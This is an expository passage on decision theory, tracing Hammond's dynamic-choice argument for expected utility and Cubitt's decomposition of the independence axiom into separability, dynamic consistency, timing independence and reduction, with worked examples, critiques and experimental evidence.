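# Cubitt's decomposition of Hammond's dynamic-choice argument for expected utility

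## Hammond's argument from decision trees to expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses among options whose results depend on chance. Critics have mostly targeted two of its assumptions. One is that the agent can rank all its options in a single order. The other is the independence axiom, which governs how a preference between two gambles carries over to larger gambles that contain them. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, the economist Peter Hammond (1988) argued that both can be derived from seemingly modest requirements on how an agent acts when it faces several decisions in sequence. In *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, the economist Robin Cubitt (1996) separated the requirements in Hammond's argument and found that different ones support the two assumptions.

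### Expected utility and the common ratio pattern

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. An agent maximizes expected utility if some function u assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the larger probability-weighted sum of those numbers, U(p) = Σ p(y)u(y). The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, so we can choose two of its values freely.

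In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms that hold exactly when such a function exists. Modern presentations usually list four. Preferences are complete (the agent can compare every pair of lotteries) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C); together these two make up the ordering axiom. They are also continuous: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth is independence. Write A ≿ B for "A is at least as good as B", and qA + (1 − q)C for the lottery that gives a chance q of A and otherwise C. Then for all lotteries A, B and C, and every probability q above zero,

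A ≿ B if and only if qA + (1 − q)C ≿ qB + (1 − q)C.

The idea behind the formula is that C appears on both sides. If C comes up, the agent's choice of mixture makes no difference. Otherwise, the agent gets A or B, which it has already ranked.

Suppose an agent prefers £8 for sure to an 80% chance of £14, but also prefers a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8, where a failed gamble yields nothing. Each preference seems reasonable by itself. In the first choice, the agent gives up some expected money for certainty. In the second, both options will probably yield nothing, and the bigger prize may seem to justify a chance that is five percentage points lower. But no utility function fits both preferences. If u(£14) = 1 and u(£0) = 0, the first requires u(£8) > 0.8. The second requires 0.2 > 0.25 × u(£8), so u(£8) < 0.8. Risk aversion cannot reconcile them, because expected utility theory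 represents it here only through the value of u(£8), and no value satisfies both inequalities.

This reversal violates the independence axiom. The second choice cuts both chances of winning in the first to a quarter, so the sure £8 becomes a 25% chance of £8, and the 80% chance of £14 becomes a 20% chance. Decision theorists call the reversal the common ratio pattern. It belongs to a family of examples that the French economist Maurice Allais put forward in 1953 against expected utility theory.

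### Decision trees and Hammond's three requirements

A critic of independence can decline to accept the formula, so Hammond started from behaviour instead. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the 1988 argument as the first step in a theory of ethics. The argument's basic object is the decision tree, a diagram made up of choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch; chance nodes, where the branch is determined at random with known probabilities; and final outcomes at the tips, which Hammond calls "consequences". A rule of behaviour marks one or more branches as acceptable at each choice node.

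The example uses two decision trees. In the *immediate* tree, the agent chooses at once between a 25% chance of £8 and a 20% chance of £14. In the *delayed* tree, a chance event comes first. The agent has a 75% chance of getting nothing and making no choice, and a 25% chance of reaching a choice node, where it chooses between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14.

Hammond's first requirement is that the rule cover every finite decision tree, including purely hypothetical ones. His *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* describes this domain as only "almost" unrestricted, because it leaves out branches with probability zero. The exclusion is necessary because, if q could be zero, the independence formula would have the same lottery C on both sides, and the agent would have to be indifferent between all options. The exclusion matters little for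 a single agent but more in game theory, where the merits of a strategy depend on what would follow moves that nobody is expected to make.

The second requirement concerns subtrees. A subtree consists of a node and everything after it, and the agent must choose in it exactly as it would if the subtree were the whole problem. In the delayed tree, then, an agent that reaches the choice node must choose as if it had just been offered £8 or the gamble, with no history. Hammond regards this requirement as "almost tautological", because he thinks an agent at a node faces only what lies ahead. An agent might have resolved earlier to take the gamble and consider that resolution binding, but Hammond replies that if the resolution matters, it belongs in the description of the outcomes. He sometimes calls the requirement dynamic consistency. Later writers mostly call it separability, and use "dynamic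 consistency" for agreement between what an agent plans and what it then does.

The third requirement is consequentialism, a term Hammond uses in a technical sense distinct from the ethical doctrine. A tree's feasible set contains the lotteries over final outcomes that the agent could bring about by following some plan. Its choice set contains those feasible lotteries that could result from acceptable behaviour. Consequentialism requires any two trees with the same feasible set to have the same choice set, whatever their shapes.

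The immediate and delayed trees have the same feasible set. In the delayed tree, planning to take the £8 gives a 25% chance of £8, and planning to gamble gives a 20% chance of £14, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

### From the requirements to expected utility

The common ratio agent takes £8 when the only alternative is an 80% chance of £14. The subtree requirement implies that it also takes the £8 at the choice node of the delayed tree, so that tree yields a 25% chance of £8. Consequentialism then requires the immediate tree to yield the same lottery, but the agent contradicts this by picking the 20% chance of £14 there.

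The argument does not depend on the particular numbers. In the general case, the agent reaches a choice between A and B with probability q and otherwise receives C. At that choice node, it chooses as it would if it faced A and B alone. Consequentialism then requires the corresponding choice when the agent chooses directly between qA + (1 − q)C and qB + (1 − q)C, which gives the independence axiom.

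The ordering axiom comes from trees of another kind. Define A ≿ B to mean that A is acceptable when A and B are the only options. Completeness is then automatic, because the rule must mark something as acceptable. For transitivity, take any menu of lotteries that includes A and B, and build a tree in which the agent either takes one of the other lotteries at once or moves on to a second node offering just A and B. Two facts follow from the subtree requirement and consequentialism:

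- If A is acceptable from the whole menu, it must be acceptable at the second node, so A ≿ B.
- If A is acceptable from the whole menu and B ≿ A, then moving on to the second node is acceptable and so is taking B there, which makes B acceptable from the whole menu as well.

Suppose that A ≿ B and B ≿ C, and that all three are on offer. At least one must be acceptable. If C is acceptable, then by the second fact B is too, and if B is acceptable, so is A. So A is always acceptable from the three, and by the first fact A ≿ C.

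Conversely, any ordering that satisfies independence generates behaviour that meets all three requirements, so Hammond can say that the requirements restrict behaviour in no other way. They do not imply expected utility on their own. Hammond gives a counterexample with three outcomes, in which an agent chooses by the probability of the best outcome and uses the probability of the second-best only to break ties. This agent's preferences satisfy ordering and independence, but no utility function represents them.

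To exclude such agents, Hammond adds a continuity condition. If a branch stays acceptable along a sequence of trees that differ only in their probabilities, and those probabilities converge to positive values, the branch must also be acceptable in the limit. The tie-breaking agent violates this condition. Suppose one option gives the best outcome with probability slightly above one half and otherwise the worst, and the other gives the best outcome with probability exactly one half and otherwise the second-best. The agent takes the first option however small the excess over one half, but switches to the second when the excess reaches zero. With continuity in place, a standard theorem that Herstein and Milnor proved in 1953 gives the function u.

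### Regret and incomplete models

Hammond has since changed the argument's motivation. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, begins with a story by Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory, who had found that his own answers to Allais's example violated independence. A man is buying a new car that costs $2,134.56 without a radio and $2,228.41 with one. The difference looks small to him, so he leans towards the radio. Then he sees that he would never pay $93.85 to put a radio in a car he already owned, and that he was about to make a mistake. Hammond wants rationality to consist in avoiding mistakes of this sort, which the agent could have foreseen. Bad luck after a sensible gamble does not count as such a mistake. The feeling of regret does not count either, and if it matters, it is part of the outcome.

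Formally, some lotteries in any set of available lotteries may be regrettable, but not all of them can be. Pairwise preferences are "prerational" if some rule of behaviour leads, in every finite tree and every subtree, to exactly the feasible lotteries that are not regrettable. Hammond proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they satisfy ordering, independence and a counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities. When all probabilities are given, adding continuity again yields expected utility.

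The common ratio agent does look worse in this light. At the start of the delayed tree it prefers a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8, but it can foresee that it will take the £8 if it gets the chance. It therefore ends up with a lottery it considers inferior to one it could have had. This is a foreseeable loss by the agent's own standards at the start, though not yet a money pump, in which an agent pays for something it could have kept or had for free. At the choice node, however, the agent is glad to take the £8, and the definition of prerationality stipulates that the two standpoints must agree. The formal structure has hardly changed since 1988, except that a single condition on all trees and subtrees now covers what consequentialism and the subtree requirement covered separately. Completeness still comes from the definitions, because an agent that finds two options incomparable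 must nevertheless take one, and the preference relation records only what it takes.

Three years later, Hammond (2025) made a more serious change. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, he concedes that past work on rational choice in decision trees, including his own, is "seriously limited in its relevance" because it assumes that the agent sees the whole tree. For example, Homer's sailors thought they were choosing between a short route past the Sirens' island and a long detour, but their tree lacked the node at which, after hearing the singing, they would stay and die. Chess players know every branch in principle, but tables of perfect play exist only for positions with at most seven pieces.

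Hammond's remedy is to let the agent cut the tree short and, at each cut, estimate the expected utility it would have calculated if it could have analysed the missing part. A chess player does much the same when looking four moves ahead and then judging the position. The agent can also assign a probability η to some development it cannot model in detail, and value a branch at (1 − η)v + ηv⁺, where v is the branch's value if the model holds and v⁺ is a guess at its value if it does not. Hammond finds that the earlier theorems also hold for these truncated trees. However, they do not constrain the quality of the estimates, and he accepts that full rationality would also require properly justified estimates. In practice, he advises maximizing estimated expected value in the best model available and being ready to revise the model before each new decision.

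This weakens the original argument. The derivation of independence compares what an agent does at a node with what it would do if that node were the start of its problem. An agent that has revised its model before reaching the node is no longer in the subtree it foresaw, so a change of mind there need not be inconsistent. The argument then supports only coherence relative to the agent's current model.

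### Several jobs for one requirement

Hammond opens the 1988 paper by calling it "almost unquestioned" that acts are valued by their consequences. The philosopher Isaac Levi reads him as believing that much of the controversy over ordering and independence would be resolved if people saw what this hypothesis implies. But Hammond acknowledges that his proofs require something stronger than the hypothesis as first stated. Someone may hold that only outcomes matter and still think that the shape of a decision tree can affect which outcomes to choose.

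The argument also depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose the common ratio agent protests that getting nothing after turning down a sure £8 is worse than just getting nothing. If these are two different outcomes, the immediate and delayed trees no longer have the same feasible set, and the contradiction disappears. Hammond admits that widening the outcomes far enough can turn consequentialism into a tautology, and would rather people argued about which outcomes belong in the domain. This is reasonable, but it means that the requirement has no force against the common ratio pattern until that argument is settled.

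The main difficulty is that the proofs use consequentialism for quite different purposes. The trees used to prove transitivity need no chance event before a choice. They only regroup a menu, so that the agent picks in two steps what it could have picked in one. The tree used to prove independence moves a choice from before a chance event to after it, and it matches the tree where the agent chooses first only if the agent treats a 25% chance followed by an 80% chance as a 20% chance. An agent might accept regrouping the menu but not moving the choice, or accept moving the choice but not multiplying the probabilities. Saying that such an agent "rejects consequentialism" does not help much in deciding whether it is irrational.

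Hammond's own earlier work suggests that the argument for ordering can be separated from the argument for independence. According to the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, a list of his papers with abstracts, he had already shown in 1977 that an individual's one-off choices extend to consistent choices in every sequential problem if and only if they correspond to an ordering. That result does not involve independence. Cubitt went on to derive independence and ordering from distinct restrictions on sequential choice. Hammond's later paper with Horst Zank, *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, follows Cubitt in starting from separate principles.

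## Cubitt's separate principles and how they yield independence

Cubitt, like Hammond, defines preferences in terms of choice, so independence is a claim about behaviour in two problems: a choice between A and B, and a choice between qA + (1 − q)C and qB + (1 − q)C. A critic can fairly ask why the choice in one problem should determine the choice in the other.

*Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* (Hey and Paradiso, 1999) describes the answer given by Cubitt and others, that independence is a combination of several principles of dynamic choice. We can see how these principles combine by placing three more problems between the two, so that each problem differs from the next in one respect. This sequence is reconstructed from definitions in later papers by Cubitt and others, not copied from Cubitt's proofs.

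### Five problems

1. *The simple choice.* The agent chooses between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14.
2. *The delayed choice.* The agent first faces a 75% chance of getting nothing. If it survives, it chooses between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14.
3. *The plan.* The agent is at the start of the delayed choice and decides what it will do if it survives. It remains free to do something else.
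4. *The commitment.* The chance events are the same and come in the same order, but the agent must pick its option before the first of them and cannot change it later.
5. *The one-stage choice.* The agent chooses between a 25% chance of £8 and a 20% chance of £14, and a single draw decides the result.

Each problem has a safe option, which leads to the £8, and a risky option, which leads to the £14. The common ratio agent takes the safe option in the simple choice and the risky one in the one-stage choice, so it must switch somewhere in between. Each of the four principles rules out a switch between two neighbouring problems.

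### The four principles

In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) represent an agent's choices by a function that picks one option at every choice node of every tree. For any choice node n in a tree T, they write T\*(n) for a free-standing tree identical to the part of T that begins at n. Separability holds if the agent's choice at n always corresponds to its choice at the start of T\*(n). After the first chance event, what remains of the delayed choice is identical to the simple choice, so separability requires the agent to make the same choice in both.

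This excludes any influence from the agent's history or from branches it can no longer reach. The form of the history does not matter either. Cubitt and colleagues also describe a tree in which the agent must survive six risks in a row, which together leave the same 25% chance of reaching the choice. Separability requires the same decision there.

Dynamic consistency connects the delayed choice with the plan by requiring the agent to do, at each choice node, what it planned at the start to do there. What this requires depends on the definition of a plan. Hammond's plans name a choice at every choice node in the tree, while Cubitt's, as Hey and Paradiso report, cover only the nodes the agent can reach by carrying out the earlier parts of the plan. The two definitions agree for the delayed choice, which has a single choice node. In longer trees, an agent with a plan of Cubitt's kind need not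 have decided what to do after departing from it. If several plans can be equally acceptable, the principle needs a slightly different wording. In the most popular one, given by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, if a plan is choosable at the start, its continuation must be choosable at any later point.

Timing independence requires that the option an agent would commit to before the chance event be the same one it plans to take when it can still choose afterwards. An agent can violate this principle even if it carries out all its plans. At the start of the delayed choice, the common ratio agent would rather have the risky option. But if it foresees that it will take the £8 after surviving, it may plan to take the £8, since it would not carry out any other plan. It then does what it planned, which satisfies dynamic consistency. If it could bind itself in advance, however, it would commit to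 the risky option, which violates timing independence.

Some authors treat these two links as one, because nobody can observe a plan. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, therefore replaces the plan with a second tree, in which the agent makes every decision before any uncertainty resolves but the events keep their original order. Etchart-Vincent calls an agent dynamically consistent if it makes the same choices in both trees, a condition that links the delayed choice directly to the commitment. The agent that plans on the £8 and takes it fails this test and satisfies only a weaker condition, which Etchart-Vincent calls "behavioural consistency".

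Hey and Paradiso use "timing independence" for the same combined step. In this wider sense, it makes no difference whether the agent must commit before a chance event or may choose after it. *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) also uses timing independence as one of four principles to classify explanations of the common ratio pattern.

Reduction connects the commitment problem with the one-stage choice. Suppose a two-stage lottery gives the lottery P with probability q and otherwise the lottery R. The agent must treat it as the one-stage lottery that gives each outcome x with probability qP(x) + (1 − q)R(x). In the example, a 25% chance of an 80% chance of £14 counts as a 20% chance of £14. The agent decides only once in each problem, at the beginning, so it has no later chance to change its mind. An agent violates reduction if it cares how many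 stages a lottery has, even when the final probabilities are the same.

### The derivation

Suppose the agent takes the £8 in the simple choice. By separability, it also takes the £8 in the delayed choice if it survives. By dynamic consistency, it must have planned to do so. By timing independence, it would have committed to the £8 if it had been required to commit. By reduction, it then takes the 25% chance of £8 in the one-stage choice. The common ratio agent takes the 20% chance of £14 instead, so it must violate at least one of the four principles.

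For the general form, replace the £8 and the gamble with any lotteries A and B, the outcome of failing to survive with any lottery C, and the 25% with any probability q between zero and one. The following statements are then equivalent:

- The agent takes A rather than B.
- With probability q it reaches a choice between A and B, otherwise it receives C, and at the choice it takes A.
- At the start of that tree, it plans to take A.
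- At the start, it would commit to A rather than B.
- It takes qA + (1 − q)C rather than qB + (1 − q)C.

The equivalence of the first and last statements is the independence axiom. Each step works in both directions because an agent with only two options takes B if it does not take A. If ties are possible, we can replace "takes A" with "finds A acceptable" throughout. The derivation uses neither transitivity nor continuity. For given A, B, C and q, it involves only these five problems, far fewer than Hammond's domain of all finite trees.

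Because there are only two options, each violated principle is a switch between the safe and the risky one. An agent that violates independence ends on a different option from the one it started on, so it must have switched once or three times. An agent whose first and last choices are the same may have switched zero, two or four times, so those two choices alone don't show whether it has violated any of the principles.

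The four principles together are sufficient for independence, but someone can also satisfy independence while violating two of them, because the two violations can cancel out. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment in which more than a quarter of the subjects satisfied independence but violated two dynamic axioms. The experiment covered three such axioms, with timing independence treated as part of dynamic consistency, so violations could cancel out only if there were exactly two.

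### Why ordering needs different requirements

Defining preference through choice already guarantees completeness, so only transitivity remains to be established. Suppose an agent chooses £8 over an 80% chance of £14, the 80% chance of £14 over a 50% chance of £20, and the 50% chance of £20 over £8, so that its preferences form a cycle.

Suppose the agent picks the £8 when offered all three on a single menu. Hammond's proof splits the menu, so that the agent either takes the 80% chance of £14 at once or moves on to choose between the £8 and the 50% chance of £20. If splitting the menu makes no difference, the agent plans to move on and take the £8. By dynamic consistency, it takes the £8 at the second node. By separability, it also takes the £8 when offered only the £8 and the 50% chance of £20, which contradicts our assumption that it takes the 50% chance of £20.

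Whichever of the three options the agent picks, it must also choose that option over each of the other two in a pairwise choice. If its preferences are cyclic, no option meets this condition, because the agent prefers one of the others to it. So an agent that satisfies the requirements cannot have cyclic preferences.

No chance event precedes a choice here, so the argument needs neither timing independence nor reduction. It instead needs the principle that, in a tree without chance events, the agent plans to reach whatever it would pick from a single menu of everything within reach. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, by Hammond and Zank, includes a principle called "reduction of sequential choice", a name that fits this idea.

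The arguments for independence and ordering both use separability and dynamic consistency, but the first requires the agent to disregard a risk it happened to survive, while the second requires it to disregard an option it has just turned down. A person could reasonably accept one of these requirements without accepting the other. This is one way to understand Cubitt's conclusion that different requirements on dynamic choice rationalize independence and ordering.

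Two examples confirm that neither axiom implies the other. The first is a committee of three expected-utility maximizers that decides between any two options by majority vote. One member ranks three outcomes x, y, z from best to worst, another ranks them y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. The committee chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each time by two votes to one. Its preferences are cyclic, but they satisfy independence. Mixing both options with the same lottery C multiplies each member's difference in expected utility by q, so nobody's vote changes. The committee can make the same choice in all five problems.

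The second example is an agent that assigns utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 to £0, £8 and £14. It maximizes expected utility, except that it reduces the value of every risky lottery by a tenth. It values a sure £8 at 0.75 and an 80% chance of £14 at 0.72, so it takes the £8. But it values a 20% chance of £14 at 0.18 and a 25% chance of £8 at about 0.17, so it shows the common ratio pattern. The agent gives every lottery one fixed value, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. In a tree where no chance event precedes a choice, it reaches the lottery with the highest value however the menu is divided.

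### How both sets relate to consequentialism

Hammond's consequentialism covers both arguments, because the delayed choice, the commitment and the one-stage choice all have the same feasible set, and the menu of three lotteries has the same feasible set as its two-step version. But each argument uses only part of consequentialism. The committee violates it in trees that split up a menu, whereas the agent that marks down risk violates either consequentialism or separability, but only when chance comes before a choice.

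Hammond and Zank derive the separate principles from a single consequentialist hypothesis, which they apply both to whole trees and to the subtrees that remain when the agent is partway through. A subtree has the same feasible set as a free-standing copy of itself, so applying the hypothesis to both gives separability. Applying it to whole trees makes the number of stages and the order of commitment and chance irrelevant. The same behaviour must also satisfy the hypothesis at the start and at every later node, so plan and action cannot conflict.

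The derivation shows that the principles have a common source and are not an arbitrary list. But it gives them little extra support, because anyone who doubts one of them has the same reason to doubt a hypothesis that implies it.

### Other names and other derivations

Cubitt's paper also extends the work of the philosopher Edward McClennen, who had divided up the argument in a 1990 book. In the chapter *Consequentialist constructions*, McClennen compares Hammond's principle with his own four conditions and finds the two frameworks closely related. His conditions correspond well to the four links. One of them, normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, requires the agent to evaluate plans the same way whether it decides as it goes along or picks a complete strategy at the start. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, uses three conditions: dynamic consistency, separability and "plan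 reduction".

The word "consequentialism" causes the most confusion. Hammond uses it for almost the whole chain, but many later writers use it for separability alone.

| Problems linked | Principle | McClennen | Etchart-Vincent | Hammond (1988) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choice and delayed choice | Separability | Separability | Consequentialism | Consistency |
| Delayed choice and plan | Dynamic consistency | Dynamic consistency | Dynamic consistency | Consequentialism |
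| Plan and commitment | Timing independence | Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence | Dynamic consistency | Consequentialism |
| Commitment and one-stage choice | Reduction | Simple reduction | Reduction of compound lotteries | Consequentialism |

Two well-known theorems are closely related to the five-problem argument. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, proved that if separability and reduction hold, dynamic consistency is equivalent to independence. Volij (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries*, added that if dynamic consistency and either separability or reduction hold, the other is equivalent to independence. Lapied and Toquebeuf (2007) summarize both results in this form in *Consistent Dynamice Choice and Non-Expected Utility Preferences*.

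Counting how often the choice switches from one problem to the next explains the symmetry among the premises. Dynamic consistency is used here in the wide sense, which covers the whole step from the delayed choice to the commitment, so there are three links instead of four. If any two links hold, the first and last choices agree exactly when the third also holds. No premise therefore has a special role, and the theorems don't establish which one a critic of independence should give up.

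Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, derive independence without reduction, and even without given probabilities. Their example is an ice-cream vendor whose profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw the weather first and the crowd second, or the crowd first and the weather second, or put all four combinations at a single node. Sarin and Wakker require the vendor's preferences to be the same for all three drawings. They also require folding back, the usual way to solve a decision tree. Starting from the end, the analyst replaces each later gamble with the sure amount that is equally good, then uses those amounts to evaluate the earlier node. Folding back assumes separability, because the value of the warm-weather gamble does not depend on the profits in cold weather, and dynamic consistency,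 because the later valuations are used at the start.

The proof has three steps:

- With the weather first, folding back implies that the vendor's ranking of possible profits in warm weather does not depend on the profits in cold weather, and vice versa.
- With the crowd first, the same holds for profits with a big crowd and profits with a small one.
- These groupings overlap, and a theorem that W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 then implies that the ranking of profits within any set of the four combinations is independent of the profits in the rest.

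The vendor's preferences therefore have the additive form φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + φ₃(x₃) + φ₄(x₄), where x₁ to x₄ are the four profits. This gives independence but not quite expected utility, because the value of a given sum of money may still depend on the weather or the crowd.

The change of order is essential because, if the weather always comes first, folding back and the single-node drawing are compatible with a wide range of preferences that violate independence. Lapied and Toquebeuf similarly observe that, in problems without given probabilities, separability and dynamic consistency still allow departures from expected utility at the last stage when information arrives in a fixed order.

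Refusing to multiply probabilities is therefore not enough for someone who accepts folding back but rejects independence. They must also hold that it can matter which of two consecutive chance events comes first, or whether the two appear as one. Sarin and Wakker find this unreasonable in decision analysis, because the analyst's choice of how to draw the tree is arbitrary. Their argument is convincing for the vendor, who makes no decision between learning the weather and seeing the crowd, but less so when the order is a fact about the situation, such as when a person learns one result months before another and cares about the wait. Their proof also assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it adds no support for ordering.

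## Reasons for and against each principle

The common ratio agent must violate at least one of the four principles, but it can choose which. Each agent in the table keeps the common ratio pattern by giving up a different principle.

| Agent | Simple choice | Delayed choice | Plan | Commitment | One-stage choice | Principle violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Safe | Risky | Risky | Risky | Risky | Separability |
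| Naive | Safe | Safe | Risky | Risky | Risky | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Safe | Safe | Safe | Risky | Risky | Timing independence |
| Stage-by-stage | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Risky | Reduction |

Resolute choosers settle on a plan at the start and carry it out, even where they would choose differently without the plan. Naive choosers adopt the plan they like best without asking whether they will follow it. Sophisticated choosers predict their later choices and pick the best of the plans they will carry out. Stage-by-stage agents replace the last lottery with a sure amount they find equally good, then use that amount to evaluate the stage before.

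Most of these agents have defenders. The economist Chris Starmer writes in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000) that Mark Machina and Edward McClennen drop separability, Uzi Segal drops reduction, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra drop timing independence. Naive choice has no comparable advocate, and Etchart-Vincent describes it as a foil that led critics of expected utility to look for something better.

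### Separability

When the agent reaches the choice node in the delayed choice, it no longer faces the 75% risk of losing. Its choice can't affect what would have happened if it had lost, so it seems to have no reason to consider that branch. Folding back relies on this idea, as does much of game theory.

Machina argued in 1989 that risks an agent has already borne can still matter. As Cubitt and colleagues describe his account, the agent evaluates each option by the lottery that the whole tree, viewed from its start, would give if the agent took that option. In the delayed choice, the common ratio agent therefore compares the same two lotteries as in the one-stage choice, and it gambles, as it would have planned to.

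In one of Machina's examples, a mother has a treat that she cannot divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. The coin comes up for Abigail. If the mother ignored the toss, she would face the same choice as before and would want to toss again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, which seems sensible.

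Johan Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly. Once the outcomes include this difference, the mother no longer violates separability. The reply is convincing, and it suggests that the example gives little support to the common ratio agent. A fair toss makes a difference to Benjamin, but it is harder to say what difference a 75% risk makes to someone who has survived it and can now choose between £8 and a gamble. The risk may change how they feel about the prizes, but then that feeling belongs in the outcomes too.

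In his 1990 book, McClennen defends resolute choice without needing the past risk to matter in itself. The resolute agent gambles because it planned to, and it planned to because it preferred a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8. By keeping to the plan, it gets the lottery it wanted at the start, while the naive and sophisticated choosers both end up with the 25% chance of £8.

Gustafsson objects that resolute choice is plausible only until someone explains how the agent carries out its plan. Suppose the agent has survived the risk and would take the £8 if it had no plan. If it still prefers the £8, it acts against its preference at the moment of choice by gambling as planned, which he considers irrational. If adopting the plan has changed its preference, it no longer has the preferences that resolute choice was supposed to defend.

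David Gauthier suggested that an agent should keep to a plan, even against its present preference, if doing so is still better than what it could have expected without the plan. In the example, an 80% chance of £14 is better than the 25% chance of £8 that the agent would have had at the start. Gustafsson, following Michael Bratman, answers that this comparison no longer applies, because the alternative to gambling is now £8 for certain, which the agent prefers to the gamble.

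Gustafsson also considers other ways of being resolute. Adopting a plan might make the agent unable to depart from it, as the ropes did for Odysseus when he sailed past the Sirens. The agent then has an extra option at the start, and it faces the commitment problem instead of the delayed choice. Or the agent might care about keeping to its plans. Then "£8 after breaking a plan" is a different outcome from "£8", but he sees no reason to care about a past decision once the reasons for it have gone.

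A defender can reply that the agent's preferences were over whole plans from the beginning. The dilemma assumes that, at the choice node, the agent has a preference for the £8 that it must override or give up. The evidence for this preference is that the agent takes the £8 in the simple choice. But the two problems have different trees, and inferring the agent's preference in one from its choice in the other already assumes separability. An agent that ranks complete plans can have ranked the £8 first in the simple choice and the gamble first in the delayed choice all along, in which case it neither overrides a preference nor gives one up.

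Kendiukhov's example of such an agent, in *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), is an investor who evaluates an entire sequence of bets by the long-run growth rate of wealth and then sticks to the best strategy. The example is weaker than the reply it is meant to support, because when each bet multiplies wealth, the strategy with the highest growth rate also maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. An investor who reconsidered the remaining options before every bet would therefore keep the same strategy.

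The reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not explain why a risk that can no longer materialize should affect the agent's choice. If the descriptions of the outcomes contain everything the agent cares about, as Gustafsson requires, the delayed choice offers the agent nothing beyond what the simple choice offers. The defender has to say that the agent also cares how risk is spread over the outcomes, including those that did not occur.

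In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Johanna Thoma (2018) asks whether attitudes of this kind count among an agent's ends. Instrumental rationality means taking the best means to one's ends, whatever they are, and a lottery could be an end in itself or merely a means to its outcomes. Thoma uses "separability" for a condition on preferences that corresponds to independence, not for the principle about choice nodes, so her target is the whole argument for expected utility.

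If attitudes to lotteries are ends, an agent that takes the £8 at the choice node is pursuing the end it has at that point. It departs from what it wanted at the start, but Thoma argues that this cannot be shown to be instrumentally irrational. If only attitudes to outcomes are ends, making a sure loss is clearly a failure, but the agent can avoid it without changing its preferences over lotteries. Its preference for the sure £8 is not an end, so it can set that preference aside and keep to the plan. Thoma concludes that the argument against the common ratio agent depends on switching between the two standards.

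Thoma's second case also weakens Gustafsson's objection, because acting against a preference is a serious failing only if the preference expresses something the agent ultimately wants. In the first case, where lotteries are ends in themselves, she thinks even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty lose their instrumental justification. She therefore advises anyone who wants to defend a formal theory of such choices to count only attitudes to outcomes. On that view, having preferences that satisfy independence is one good way to avoid trouble, but not the only one.

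In an experiment at Nottingham, people behaved much as separability requires. Cubitt and colleagues offered participants a choice, for real money, between the £8 and the 80% chance of £14. One group chose immediately. A second group first had to pick one of eight grey squares on a screen, six of which would end the task with nothing. A third had to pick six squares in a row without hitting the single losing one. Both procedures leave a 25% chance of reaching the choice. Each participant got only one task, although giving each several would have been cheaper, because several tasks would together have formed a larger tree, and analysing each one on its own would have presupposed separability.

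Of the 377 participants, 144 reached a choice. Among those with no prior risk, 56% chose the risky option, compared with 48% of those who had survived one risk and 52% of those who had survived six. These differences could easily have arisen by chance. Machina's account predicts more gambling after a prior risk. The experimenters found no sign of this, or of the opposite effect, in which survivors feel they should not push their luck. Only four of the 144 mentioned the past when they explained their choice.

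With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from 23 percentage points less gambling after prior risk to 11 points more. But the same participants also answered hypothetical one-stage questions, where the share choosing the risky option rose from 54% to 88% when both chances of winning fell to a fifth of their original values. If participants had treated the risk they survived as part of the lottery, a similar jump should have appeared in the main task.

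Other evidence is less direct. Contestants' willingness to take risks on the game show *Deal or No Deal* seems to depend on their earlier luck, but Cubitt and colleagues point out that contestants with different histories do not face the same decision. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues had people bet on draws from an urn with unknown proportions of coloured balls, before and after a signal about the draw. Most of those who disliked unknown probabilities still satisfied separability, which the experimenters call consequentialism.

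Experiments like these describe how people choose and do not settle what is rational. Someone who believes that past risks ought to matter can say that most people are wrong to ignore them, just as a defender of expected utility can say that most people are wrong to violate independence.

### Dynamic consistency and timing independence

The economist Robert Strotz raised the problem of broken plans in 1956. In his example, as Gianna Lotito recounts in a survey of the subject, a consumer picks the best plan for future spending and later departs from it, even though everything has turned out as expected. That last condition matters because there is nothing wrong with changing a plan in response to news. In the delayed choice, the agent knew from the start that it might survive and what it could then choose.

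For such an agent, dynamic consistency is hard to reject. The naive chooser plans to gamble and then takes the £8. If separability is correct, its mistake is adopting a plan at the start that it could have known it would abandon. Taking the £8 at the choice node is not a mistake, because the chooser prefers the £8 at that point.

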